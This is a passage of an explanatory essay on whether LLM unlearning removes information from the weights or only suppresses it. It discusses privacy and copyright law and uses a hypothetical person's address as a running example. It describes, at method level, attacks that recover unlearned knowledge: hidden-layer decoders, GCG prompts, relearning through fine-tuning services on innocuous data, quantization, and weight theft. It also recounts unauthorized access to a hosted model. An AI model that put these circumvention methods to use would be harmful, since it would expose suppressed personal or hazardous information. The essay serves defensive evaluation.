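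So most of these methods leave the knowledge in the model. An ordinary API customer cannot run even that one training step, though a customer of a fine-tuning service might be able to.

### Reading the hidden layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues also tried to read the forgotten information directly from the activations, and they begin with a proof that it can be there without affecting any answer. At the last step, the model turns its final list of numbers, R, into logits:

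logits = W × R + b,

where W and b are fixed after training. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. In the earlier example, scores of 6 and 4 gave "14" a probability of 88% against "9", and scores of 9 and 7 would do the same. Now suppose that moving R in some direction adds the same amount to every logit. The model could record Hale's house number along that direction, and its answers would be the same whatever the number was.

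Let S be the secret, μ the average position along that direction for each possible value of S, τ² the random variation around that average, and ε a measure of how unevenly the direction affects the logits. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that

information about S in the next token ≤ ε² × Var(μ),

information about S in R ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²),

where N(μ) measures how spread out the values of μ are. If ε is zero, the next token reveals nothing about the secret, while R can contain any amount of information about it.

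They take this theorem as a warning about output-level unlearning, and it is one for anyone who holds the weights, but for an API customer it is rather reassuring. W stays the same whatever the customer asks, so rewording a question cannot expose a direction that W ignores. The reassurance is limited because the proof assumes that the secret appears only along that one direction, and it deals with one token at a time at the end of the model. A different question might bring the address out along another direction. Information in an earlier layer also passes through later layers, where it may still affect the answer.

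Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for such information by training a separate decoder for each layer. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's W and was trained to produce answers from that layer's activations. They used 80% of the forget set for training and the remaining 20% for testing. One question was in what year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted his stag party. Three unlearned versions of Llama 2 answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoders at layer 28, three layers before the last, all produced the correct answer, 2005.

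On TOFU, news articles and WMDP biology, the decoders also usually recovered more from the hidden layers than the models revealed in their answers. RMU had done well on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, and linear probes had found little of the targeted information in models unlearned with it, but in this test it was more vulnerable than NPO or SimNPO. The probes only try to pick the right answer letter, so their failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

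But the tests on news articles were small. A 20% share of the 100 news questions is 20 questions, so a single answer changes the score by five points. The unlearned models' ordinary answers also still showed some of the knowledge that was meant to be removed, scoring between 38.7 and 53.4 on these questions, compared with 63.7 for the original model.

A trained decoder can also contribute some of what it appears to find. For Llama 2, W contains about 131 million numbers, and training on 80 question-and-answer pairs could teach it a fair amount about the subject. A few controls would help to settle how much:

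- The researchers could train the same decoder on a retrained reference, which never saw the articles. If it also produced 2005, the answer would have come from the decoder's training or from a lucky guess. Their comparison includes the original model but no retrained one.
- They could keep all questions about one person or article on the same side of the split. TOFU's largest forget set has 20 questions for each author, so a random split would leave about 16 of them in the training portion, and some of those may give away answers to the rest.
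- They could train a decoder on shuffled answers. It would still learn what answers usually look like, and its score would show how far that alone gets it.

These controls would show whether layer 28 really contains the address, but not whether any question can make the model reveal it. To test that, researchers would need to check whether the facts the decoder recovers are also the ones that leak when people rephrase, repeat or disguise their questions.

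PARS, the group's own method, offers an indirect test. It extends NPO by also training the model so that even the best decoders at several hidden layers do badly. If the information in those layers were the main source of leaks through questions, PARS should greatly reduce those leaks.

The effect was modest. With 64 sampled replies per question, leakage on TOFU was 75.9% for NPO and 73.7% for PARS, and on news articles it was 90.9% and 80.6%. PARS was also a little more resistant to GCG. According to the paper's introduction, PARS reduced the TOFU figure by 82.7%, but the paper's table shows a fall of about 13% from the original model's 84.3%. Clearing the hidden layers may therefore help against persistent questioning, but on this evidence most of what those users would otherwise obtain still leaks.

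### Pushing the activations off course

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how methods like RMU affect a model. They used directions linked to a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal, instead of a random direction. To find each one, they trained a classifier to distinguish activations from two contrasting sets of prompts and took the direction that separated them.

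Either kind of direction made dangerous knowledge inaccessible. On Zephyr, the average score for biology and cybersecurity fell from 54.4% to 25.6% with a random direction and to 28.2% with the truthfulness direction. The truthfulness direction also raised the model's score on a test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%. The researchers found the truthfulness direction using half of that test's question-and-answer pairs, so the gain may be partly specific to the test.

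Another possible side effect is that the model refuses harmless requests. Customers would notice this at once, and the model would be hard to sell. With the refusal direction, Llama 3's WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 31.8%, while its MMLU score hardly changed, from 63.8% to 62.5%. The unlearning was a success by those two scores, but the model now refused every harmless instruction in the test, up from 3.8% before.

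The forgetting seems to depend on changing the activations substantially. When Dang and colleagues kept one random direction throughout training, the similarity between the new and old activations was only 0.11 (1 means the same direction), and the WMDP score fell to 26.5%. When they drew a new direction at every step, the changes largely cancelled out, leaving the similarity at 0.98 and the score at 53.1%. They accept that their method may be "superficial masking" rather than true erasure.

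If unlearning masks knowledge by pushing the model's activations, someone with the weights could try to push them back. An API customer can't edit activations directly, but every prompt changes them, and an unusual prompt might not trigger the push. Tampering with a model might therefore reveal something about the prompts that would break it.

### Can tampering predict what questions will extract?

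Che and colleagues tested this idea on a large scale. Tests that use prompts can only put a lower limit on what a model might reveal, since nobody can try every prompt. Che and colleagues propose that developers attack their own models' weights, much as engineers test structures under heavier loads than they expect in use.

One study tested 65 models, made up of eight snapshots from each of eight unlearning runs and one model that other researchers had released. It tested each model with five attacks through the input and six kinds of tampering. The input attacks included GCG, a similar method called AutoPrompt, and a handwritten prefix that presented the questions as part of a verified answer key. Each attack used the same added text for every question, so it could not simply force the right answer to one of them. The tampering ranged from mild changes, such as deleting the least important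 15% of the weights or training briefly on encyclopedia text, to fine-tuning on biology papers.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology, in percent, for the best snapshot from each method. Guessing gives 25%.

| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
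| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PullBack and proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 |

Tampering with the weights recovered far more knowledge than prompts did. Under representation rerouting, which sends dangerous topics to unrelated activations, the best tampering attack gained 40 points, compared with 2 for the best prompt attack. The knowledge was still in the weights, but a user limited to these prompts would have got almost none of it. Erasure of language memory, another unlearning method, was less secure against prompts, which gained 14 points.

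Even the input column may overstate what an API customer could do. GCG and AutoPrompt, the two strongest input attacks, choose their tokens using gradients, which the attacker calculates from the weights. A customer would have to develop the attack string on another model and hope that it also worked on this one. The column may also understate what a customer could do, because the five attacks didn't include long conversations in which a person adapts to each reply.

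Tampering exaggerates what prompts can do, but it may still be useful as a cautious estimate. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Milder tampering was also informative, because its success tended to rise and fall with that of the input attacks.

Che and colleagues then tried an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private. Only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, but the results of deleting weights and of training on encyclopedia text still predicted which models the attack would affect most.

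They also used the results of other attacks to predict how successful the strongest input attack on each model would be. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 if all four were input attacks and 0.83 if some could be tampering attacks, a real but small gain. The input attacks were closely correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97), which probably made them unusually good at predicting each other. A new kind of attack might be less similar to them, and tampering attacks could then improve the prediction more. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack.

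Several results limit how far a provider can rely on this:

- All 65 models came from Llama 3, and most were snapshots of the same few training runs. The researchers therefore don't treat their significance figures as formal tests.
- On a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, scores correlated with WMDP scores at 0.64. Once the researchers had allowed for this, most tampering results on WMDP were only weakly related to what remained. Success on one set of questions may say little about another.
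- In a smaller experiment, they attacked nine models with jailbreaks. Eight of these had training in refusing harmful requests, and on all eight fine-tuning beat the five input attacks. The exception was a model that its developer had trained to comply with everything. With only nine models, there was no clear correlation between tampering and prompts.
- Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation, was a harder test. Success at tampering correlated with success at Cascade, but tampering did not generally exceed it.

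The Cascade result is the most worrying for an API, because customers can hold conversations as long as they like. But it concerns refusals, and persuading a model to share what it knows may be easier than recovering knowledge that unlearning has scrambled. These experiments don't show whether a multi-turn attack would also match fine-tuning on unlearned models.

A model that resists tampering is therefore likely, though not certain, to resist questions too. Failure under tampering does not show whether a model will leak through an API, as the representation rerouting results demonstrate. Only tamper attack resistance held up well under tampering, with a top score of 36%, but that model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a test of chat quality where the original model scored 7.8.

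### Turning suppression into removal

A provider that finds the address in its weights can train a new model on the suppressed model's outputs instead of starting again from the original data. This is called distillation, and Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The new model, the student, starts from random weights and learns to match the token probabilities of the suppressed model, the teacher, on a large amount of text. If the teacher's outputs never reveal Hale's address, the student can't learn it from them, and its random starting weights don't contain it.

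Researchers first showed why the student must start from random weights. They trained a model with the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never had it. The imitation was good, but a little fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. When they instead trained a randomly initialised student on an unlearned model's outputs, the student picked up the teacher's behaviour and relearned the suppressed knowledge much more slowly.

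Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) takes less compute than training a completely new student. The developer suppresses the unwanted knowledge, damages a copy of the model by mixing random noise into its weights, and then trains the damaged copy to match the suppressed model. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but also more of everything else, so the repair takes longer.

UNDO at its strongest setting was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, in tests on small models with artificial language and arithmetic tasks. It used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining did, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted. It also made unlearning on WMDP more robust. Running UNDO to remove one address would take far too much computation, but a company could collect many requests and handle them together when it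 next distils a model for other reasons.

Distillation copies any leak in the teacher's outputs. If the teacher still gives "14" a probability of 1.2% after "Marta Hale lives at", and the training text includes that phrase, the student will learn to do the same. The provider therefore has to remove leaks from the teacher's outputs before using distillation to clean the weights.

The student was trained on the teacher's full token probabilities over a huge amount of text, which is more than most APIs reveal, yet it mostly did not acquire the suppressed abilities. This supports the view that knowledge can remain in the weights without reaching people who see only outputs. However, the training used ordinary text, with no search for prompts that might elicit the suppressed abilities from the teacher.

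## How reliable is the assumption that nobody gets more than API access?

A provider that relies on suppression needs everyone outside the company to have only API access. This may not hold, because the provider might sell customers the chance to train the model, undo its own suppression during maintenance, lose the weights to theft, or publish them.

### Customers who can train the model

A fine-tuning service lets a customer train a copy of the model without holding the weights. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who uses such a service, such as Together AI, to bring back what a model has unlearned. The attacker has never had the original model and has at most part of the forget set. They upload text related to the suppressed information that doesn't contain it.

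In one experiment, Phi-1.5, a small model, had unlearned 200 TOFU questions and answers by gradient ascent. The researchers asked it to complete a sentence that named "Promise by the Seine" as one of the famous books of an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The original model had correctly added "Le Petit Sultan", but the unlearned model wrote "Tensor Law". After the researchers trained the unlearned model on questions and answers that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", it wrote "Le Petit Sultan" again. In another experiment, an unlearned Llama 2 model named "Emily" as the defender of the house-elves. The researchers then trained it on Harry Potter excerpts from which they had cut every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and it named Hermione Granger again.

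On both tasks, the attack recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. It worked less well against models that had unlearned for longer, and on TOFU its success rate also fell after about 40 steps of relearning.

These are old results on small open models, and the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. A commercial service might inspect what customers upload, but this would not help much here because the uploads can look harmless. Someone looking for Hale could submit tennis club results and news about her neighbours, and a search of those files for her address would find nothing.

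Providers change which models customers can fine-tune, so the company has to check the assumption separately for each model that memorised Hale's page, including any it offers through a reseller.

### Repairing the copy afterwards

The provider has one advantage over someone who has published the weights, because it handles the customer's copy after training and before the customer can use it. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) apply the unlearning a second time at that point.

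Their method, K-FADE, takes a few large, carefully aimed steps instead of many small ones. Each step changes the weights θ to

θ + η G⁻¹ g,

where η is the step size. The vector g points in the direction that most quickly makes the forget set less probable. The matrix G summarises how much the model's outputs on the retain set change when the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step long in directions that the retain set barely notices and short in the others. G is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so much of the paper is about approximating it.

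The table gives percentage accuracy for the Zephyr model after eight such steps, alongside two methods from earlier sections.

| Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 |
| Erasure of language memory | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 |

None of the three survived fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues trained each model for 200 steps, with eight texts per step, and nearly all of the lost biology score came back when the texts were on related subjects. The provider can then calculate

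repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights).

Suppose one weight was 0.50 in the original model and 0.47 after unlearning, so the stored update is −0.03. A customer's training then raises it to 0.51. Adding the update again brings it to 0.48, which keeps part of the customer's change and restores part of the unlearning. This requires only one addition per weight, so it takes almost no compute compared with unlearning again.

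The biology score fell again after this repair, even for models that had trained on part of the forget set. K-FADE's update worked better than those of the other two methods. McKinney and colleagues claim only that the repair recovers some of the effect, and they offer no formal guarantee. They tested it on WMDP, not on facts about individuals, and didn't try it against a customer who expects the update and trains the copy to withstand it.

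K-FADE can also harm honest customers. After K-FADE, the model answered a question about how viruses enter cells with a string of fragments such as "Ant Ant". A university that fine-tunes the model for teaching virology may find that K-FADE has damaged the part of the model it needed.

A provider could instead keep a filter on the customer's copy. Fine-tuning can't switch the filter off, but a customer might train the copy to write addresses in a code that the filter doesn't recognise. The simplest remedy is not to offer fine-tuning on the affected model, if the provider can afford to lose the business.

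### How rounding can bring an answer back

Suppression can also fail when the provider changes the model behind the API, even if every customer stays within the API. One common change is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

The basic procedure has three steps:

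1. The software takes a block of weights and finds the largest, ignoring minus signs.
2. It divides that number by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits per weight. The result, Δ, is the distance between the values that it can store.
3. It replaces every weight in the block with the nearest multiple of Δ.

In symbols, Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ).

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8, and unlearning has changed another from 0.337 to 0.318. Δ is 0.8/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits and 0.8/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits.

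| Precision | Original model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Before quantization | 0.337 | 0.318 |
| 8 bits | 0.3375 | 0.31875 |
| 4 bits | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The change survives rounding to 8 bits but not to 4. A weight near the midpoint between two rounded values can instead move a whole step, so that a change from 0.351 to 0.349 becomes a change from 0.4 to 0.3. But if most changes are small, most weights in the two models will round to the same values.

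Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, because larger changes would damage its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, point out that experiments on MUSE use a peak learning rate of 0.00001. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 at up to 0.0003, thirty times as much. Most unlearning methods also train on a retain set to preserve the model's other abilities. On MUSE, gradient ascent with a retain set reduced the model's general performance by 18%, while gradient ascent without one removed nearly all of it.

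Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter novels, alone and with two ways of protecting the retain set. With that protection, the unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. A model unlearned with one version of gradient ascent kept 13% of its knowledge of the novels at full precision and about 89% after quantization.

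Quantization is a serious problem for a hosted service because customers may get the unlearned information without an attack or any special skill. The company might test the full-precision model, find that it gives Hale's address in 1% of replies, and approve it, but then serve a 4-bit version that gives the address far more often.

Zhang and colleagues propose larger learning rates, so that the changes survive rounding. Large steps on the forget set can damage the model, and large steps on the retain set can bias it towards that material at the expense of everything else. They therefore update only the components that matter most for the forgotten data. This helped, but they report that the results depend heavily on the settings and that the unlearned model can be unstable. For a single address, it seems more practical to check the version that customers will use and filter its replies,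 because a text filter works the same way whatever precision the weights have.

Retraining without Hale's page avoids the problem. Rounding can only return a model to something close to its earlier state, and no earlier state of the retrained model contained the page.

### Harmless updates

Further training by the provider can have the same effect as quantization. McKinney and colleagues also ran their 200 training steps on Wikitext, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. This restored the original biology scores of the models treated with RMU and erasure of language memory. K-FADE held up best on this test. Che and colleagues found that a single step on harmless biology papers could undo much of the unlearning in several other models.

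Providers update models for reasons such as improving their programming or adding a language, and the people doing that work have no reason to think about Marta Hale. The company can add its stored unlearning update after each round of training, as it would for a fine-tuning customer. But the experiments covered only short training runs, and longer training may change the weights so much that the stored update no longer works. A model that passed a test in March may therefore fail it in September, even if it is sold under the same name.

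### Stolen weights

If someone copies the weights, the API no longer limits anything, and the thief can use the relearning and activation attacks described earlier.

The reliability of this assumption depends on who is trying to get the model's weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) distinguished five classes of attacker, from amateurs with small budgets to states with very large ones, and proposed a security level to stop each. It identified 38 ways to attack the weights, including deceiving employees and a military takeover. It estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the machine learning software, while the most capable states might have more than an 80% chance.

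RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out what the middle level, which is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, would require. It lists 262 security controls, adapted from a US government standard, to counter 31 of the more feasible kinds of attack. RAND thinks companies could reach this level in stages within six to twelve months.

In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below that level. According to the Greek news site Protothema, the ratings came from two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official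 who has studied both companies, as saying that neither fully meets level three. It also reports that Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers. Anthropic said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection.

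These reports describe vulnerabilities, and none describes an actual theft. Even so, providers' security seems too weak to support a claim that state attackers can get only API access. The claim is more plausible for ordinary criminals, although a company below level three doesn't fully meet RAND's standard even for them.

Marta Hale probably has little to fear from a foreign intelligence agency stealing the model, since the agency could find her address more easily in other ways. The risk to her is that a thief, or someone who buys the model from one, posts it where anyone can download it. Dangerous biological knowledge is different because it might be the reason for the theft. A suppression method that is good enough for Hale could therefore be inadequate for the hazardous subjects WMDP covers, even on the same server.

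Better security mostly means letting fewer people and machines reach the weights. RAND's 2024 recommendations included keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, authorising fewer people to access them, and running programmes to detect insider threats. None of these measures was widely used at the time. Rosen would go further and isolate systems from outside networks. She acknowledges that this could slow the development of new models, which may explain why companies that are competing closely have not done it.

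### Unauthorised use of a hosted model

Using a model without permission is a much smaller breach than copying it, though news reports often describe any break-in at an AI company as a leak of its model. In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic cybersecurity model restricted to selected organisations. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, says that a worker at an Anthropic contractor used their existing access to get in. The group guessed where the model was hosted from how Anthropic had named earlier models, which it had learned from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company. The worker then let colleagues in. They reportedly asked the model for simple things such as websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

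Tom's Hardware reports that the group sent requests to a model hosted by Anthropic and received replies, but not that anyone copied the weights. Anthropic could end this access after discovering it, which it couldn't have done with a stolen copy.

The incident still matters for output-level unlearning because a filter may run only on the public service, with internal and preview versions left unfiltered for testing. Someone who reaches one of those versions has only API access but can query the model without its filter. The filter therefore needs to be on every route to the model, including those that only contractors and staff are supposed to know about.

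### Weights that the provider publishes

A company may publish the weights of a model that it first offered only through an API. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after it launched a chatbot built on the model. It released the base model from the end of pretraining, without the later training that turned it into a chatbot. The release had nothing to do with unlearning, but if a company suppresses an address during later training and then publishes an earlier version of the model, the published weights will contain the address without the suppression.

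Publishing the weights is easier to prepare for than theft because the provider chooses the date. Before release, it can review the information it has suppressed and decide whether to remove it properly, for instance by distillation. Fine-tuning alone wouldn't be enough, and McKinney and colleagues say their method is not an effective defence once attackers have the weights. The provider can also keep the weights private.

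To prepare for a release, the company needs a record of what it has suppressed. Suppose it handled Hale's complaint two years ago by adding one line to a filter. If the people preparing the release have never seen that filter, they will publish her address without knowing it. But the record has to include her name, and perhaps her address, which is a drawback of filtering that Bogen and colleagues pointed out.

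### Why the date of the copy matters

A filter protects Hale only while it is running, but a copy of the weights keeps whatever they encoded when it was made. Suppose the company trains its model in January, adds a filter in March, fine-tunes the model in June to suppress the address, and in September replaces it with a new model distilled from the suppressed one.

| Date of the copy | What the weights contain | What its holder has to do to get the address |
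|---|---|---|
| February | The address | Ask for it |
| April | The address, because the filter isn't in the weights | Ask for it |
| July | Probably the address, suppressed | Ask repeatedly, relearn it or search the activations |
| October | Only what the suppressed model's outputs revealed during distillation | Hope that something leaked |

To an API customer, April's filter and July's fine-tuning may look equally effective, or the filter may even look better if it catches more questions. But if someone steals the weights, the filter gives no more protection than there was in February.

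The October row also assumes that the thief takes the current model. If the company kept the January version as a backup, a thief who finds it gets the address, however well the company cleaned the current model. The company therefore needs to either delete old versions or give them the same protection as the current one.

Some guardrails act so deep inside the system that they are easy to mistake for a change to the model. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that breaks a layer's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They pick out features that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. For each prompt, the system counts the share of tokens that activate any of these features. It intervenes only if that share is above a threshold, forcing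 the features to a large negative value, which stops the model from using the knowledge. They set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary retain texts exceed it.

Muhamed and colleagues tested their autoencoder guardrail on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, using only the WMDP biology questions that the model had answered correctly in every order of the options. Accuracy fell from 100% to 29.6%, compared with 50% for RMU, and the model kept 99.3% of its score on a similar selection of MMLU questions. They also report stronger resistance to relearning than methods that train the weights. That could help a provider who keeps the guardrail running over a customer's fine-tuned copy, but a thief could run the original weights without the autoencoder.

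How long the protection has to last depends on the information. Hale might move within three years, after which the old address would matter much less. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous would probably still be dangerous in ten years, so a provider that only suppresses them has to keep every copy of the weights safe that whole time. If the chance of theft were 2% a year (nobody knows the real figure), the chance of at least one theft in those ten years would be about 18%.

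## Do privacy and copyright law judge the outputs or the weights?

Suppose the company's security never fails and its filter catches every question about Marta Hale. Nobody outside the company will learn her address from the model, but the address is still in the weights on the company's machines. From a security point of view, this is harmless as long as both conditions hold. The law can be stricter. A clinic that has to delete a patient's file, for example, can't comply by restricting access to it, because some legal duties concern what an organisation holds or copies, regardless of who can see it.

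Regulators and courts still disagree about whether weights are enough like a file for such duties to apply. Their answers differ between personal data and copyrighted text, and sometimes between countries.

### What Hale can ask the company to erase

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to be forgotten on several grounds, for example when an organisation no longer needs their data or processed it unlawfully. The right has exceptions, such as when keeping the data serves the public interest. Bogen and colleagues note that papers on unlearning often take the article to cover trained models as well as training data, although this is still debated. They think it would be extreme to read the article as requiring a company to delete a whole model because one person asked to be forgotten.

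The training data is the simpler part. If the company still has a copy of the web page with Hale's address, filtering the model's answers doesn't delete that copy.

For the model itself, much depends on Hale's complaint. If she objects that the company used her data without consent, Bogen and colleagues say that suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy. If she wants people to stop finding her address, they say the closest parallel is a 2019 ruling on search engines by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Google had to stop showing certain links in response to searches for a person's name, but did not necessarily have to delete the information from its storage. The court wanted measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links through those searches.

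This supports output-level unlearning, and the standard does not require perfection. But a search engine points to pages that other people publish, whereas the company chose the training data and trained the model on it, so a court could reasonably expect more of the company.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so a provider might argue that its weights contain none. Hamburg's data protection authority took this view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, not information about identifiable people. On that view, Hale can make demands about the system's answers but has no right to erasure from the model.

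The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, declined to adopt this as a general rule five months later. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model designed to provide personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, never qualifies. Any other model qualifies only if both of these are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

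- someone extracts personal data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- someone obtains personal data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The second condition is close to an output-level test, but the first concerns the weights. API-only access doesn't exempt a provider from the first condition, because regulators must consider every means that the provider itself or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, as well as unintended disclosure of the model. The EDPB acknowledges that measures aimed at outputs may make disclosure through queries less likely without affecting direct extraction.

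With a perfect filter, a customer has no chance of getting Hale's address, but an employee who ran the same model without the filter would get it in about half of the replies. Whether an employee is "reasonably likely" to do so is open to argument, but the company can't call the weights anonymous merely because the filter hides the address from customers.

Access still matters to the assessment. The EDPB says regulators should consider the cost and time an attacker would need, and accepts that they may require different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. A hosted model presumably falls between the two.

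Passing tests doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows resistance only to the attacks the provider tried. The EDPB's examples of attacks include membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. Providers should also document the threat model behind their protective measures. Thaker and colleagues found that most unlearning papers lack one. If the documentation doesn't show that the measures work, a regulator may find that the provider breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything.

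A model that fails the anonymity test can still be lawful, but the GDPR applies to it, so the provider needs a legal basis for processing the personal data. One possible basis is "legitimate interest", which requires weighing the provider's reasons against people's rights. The EDPB lists measures that can count in the provider's favor if they go beyond what the law already requires, including output filters and training that attempts to remove or suppress personal data. This gives providers a reason to use filters, but it doesn't establish that a filter satisfies an erasure request.

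If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or even the model. They may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. If the provider makes the model anonymous and can show that operating it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to its operation. This gives providers a legal incentive to remove personal data instead of suppressing it.

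### French guidance on filters

The French regulator, the Commission Nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés (CNIL), has said more about how this works in practice. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) separates the status of a model from the status of a system built around it. A model may contain personal data, but robust measures in the surrounding system may sometimes take *use of the system* outside the GDPR. (The page carries a January 2026 date, but MLex's *AI model providers get French privacy watchdog's views on GDPR applicability* (2025) shows that CNIL had issued this guidance by July 2025.)

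This is the closest European regulators come to endorsing an output-level standard, and the conditions are demanding. In every case, the provider must attack its own system and document the results. It should also consider known ways around output filters. CNIL says that restricting access can make re-identification less likely but doesn't automatically make the risk insignificant.

A hospital that rents a model through an API may be able to show that it isn't processing personal data from the training set if the system reliably keeps that data out of its outputs. The provider still holds a model that isn't anonymous, and has its own obligations for it.

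CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) deals with requests like Hale's. People can exercise their rights over a model as well as its training data, unless the model is anonymous. Under this guidance, her request might go as follows:

1. Hale tells the company where the page appeared and which prompts produce her address. The company may need this help, because it usually can't identify one person's data inside a model.
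2. If the company still has the training data, it looks for her there. It also queries the model with carefully chosen prompts.
3. It tells her what it found, with examples of the outputs. If it can't rule out that the model has memorised her data, it should say so.
4. It decides on a response that is proportionate to the harm and to the cost of preventing it.

The second step can mislead both sides, because a chatbot that gives Hale's correct address may have found it by searching the web or produced it by chance. If it searched the web, changing the model would achieve nothing. CNIL warns about both possibilities and says that a person who gets data from an added database may need to complain to whoever added it.

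For the fourth step, CNIL finds retraining expensive and filters imperfect. The company should consider how sensitive the data is and what harm its disclosure could do. For example, disclosing a home address could endanger someone hiding from a former partner but matter little to someone whose address is in the phone book. The company may weigh these factors against the financial, human and environmental burden of retraining.

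CNIL accepts filters when retraining is disproportionate. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that providers must then use robust filters or similar measures, and that they may otherwise retrain periodically so that one run covers many requests. According to *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, providers must be able to show that their chosen method is robust and effective. This is guidance, not a decision on an actual request, so a regulator or court could still find a particular filter inadequate.

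PPC Land reports that CNIL also prefers general rules against producing personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have complained. This is good advice for Hale, because a general rule neither stores her address nor singles her out. It would probably also protect some people who never thought to complain. But it might block harmless questions, such as where a plumber has his workshop.

In France, as on the Hamburg view, Hale may get a change in the answers while the weights stay as they were. But in France the company has to explain why it isn't retraining, and CNIL ties its position to the current state of the technology, so a filter that is acceptable now may not be once companies can reliably remove one person's data from a model.

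### From song lyrics to a copy in the weights

Copyright law includes a right to control copying, which can apply even if nobody sees the copy. In the EU, this right covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent copies in any form. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and composers in Germany, relied on it when suing OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) describes the judgment of 11 November 2025.

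GEMA had given ChatGPT simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of the pop song "Atemlos", and received lyrics that were sometimes exact and sometimes slightly altered. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, only patterns learned from the whole training set, and that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to write.

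The court reasoned from the answers back to the model:

1. The lyrics were too long and complex for the matches to be a coincidence, so the model must have memorised them.
2. If a simple prompt can reproduce lyrics from the training data, the model contains them. It doesn't matter whether one calls this storage or the reflection of learned patterns.
3. People can perceive the lyrics only with technical help, through the chatbot, but a copy of that kind is still a copy.
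4. The lyrics in the model and the lyrics in the answers are therefore two separate reproductions, and OpenAI needed permission for both.

The court treated the outputs as evidence of a copy in the weights, and it treated that copy as an infringement in itself. It did not need to know exactly what data OpenAI had used or how memorisation works.

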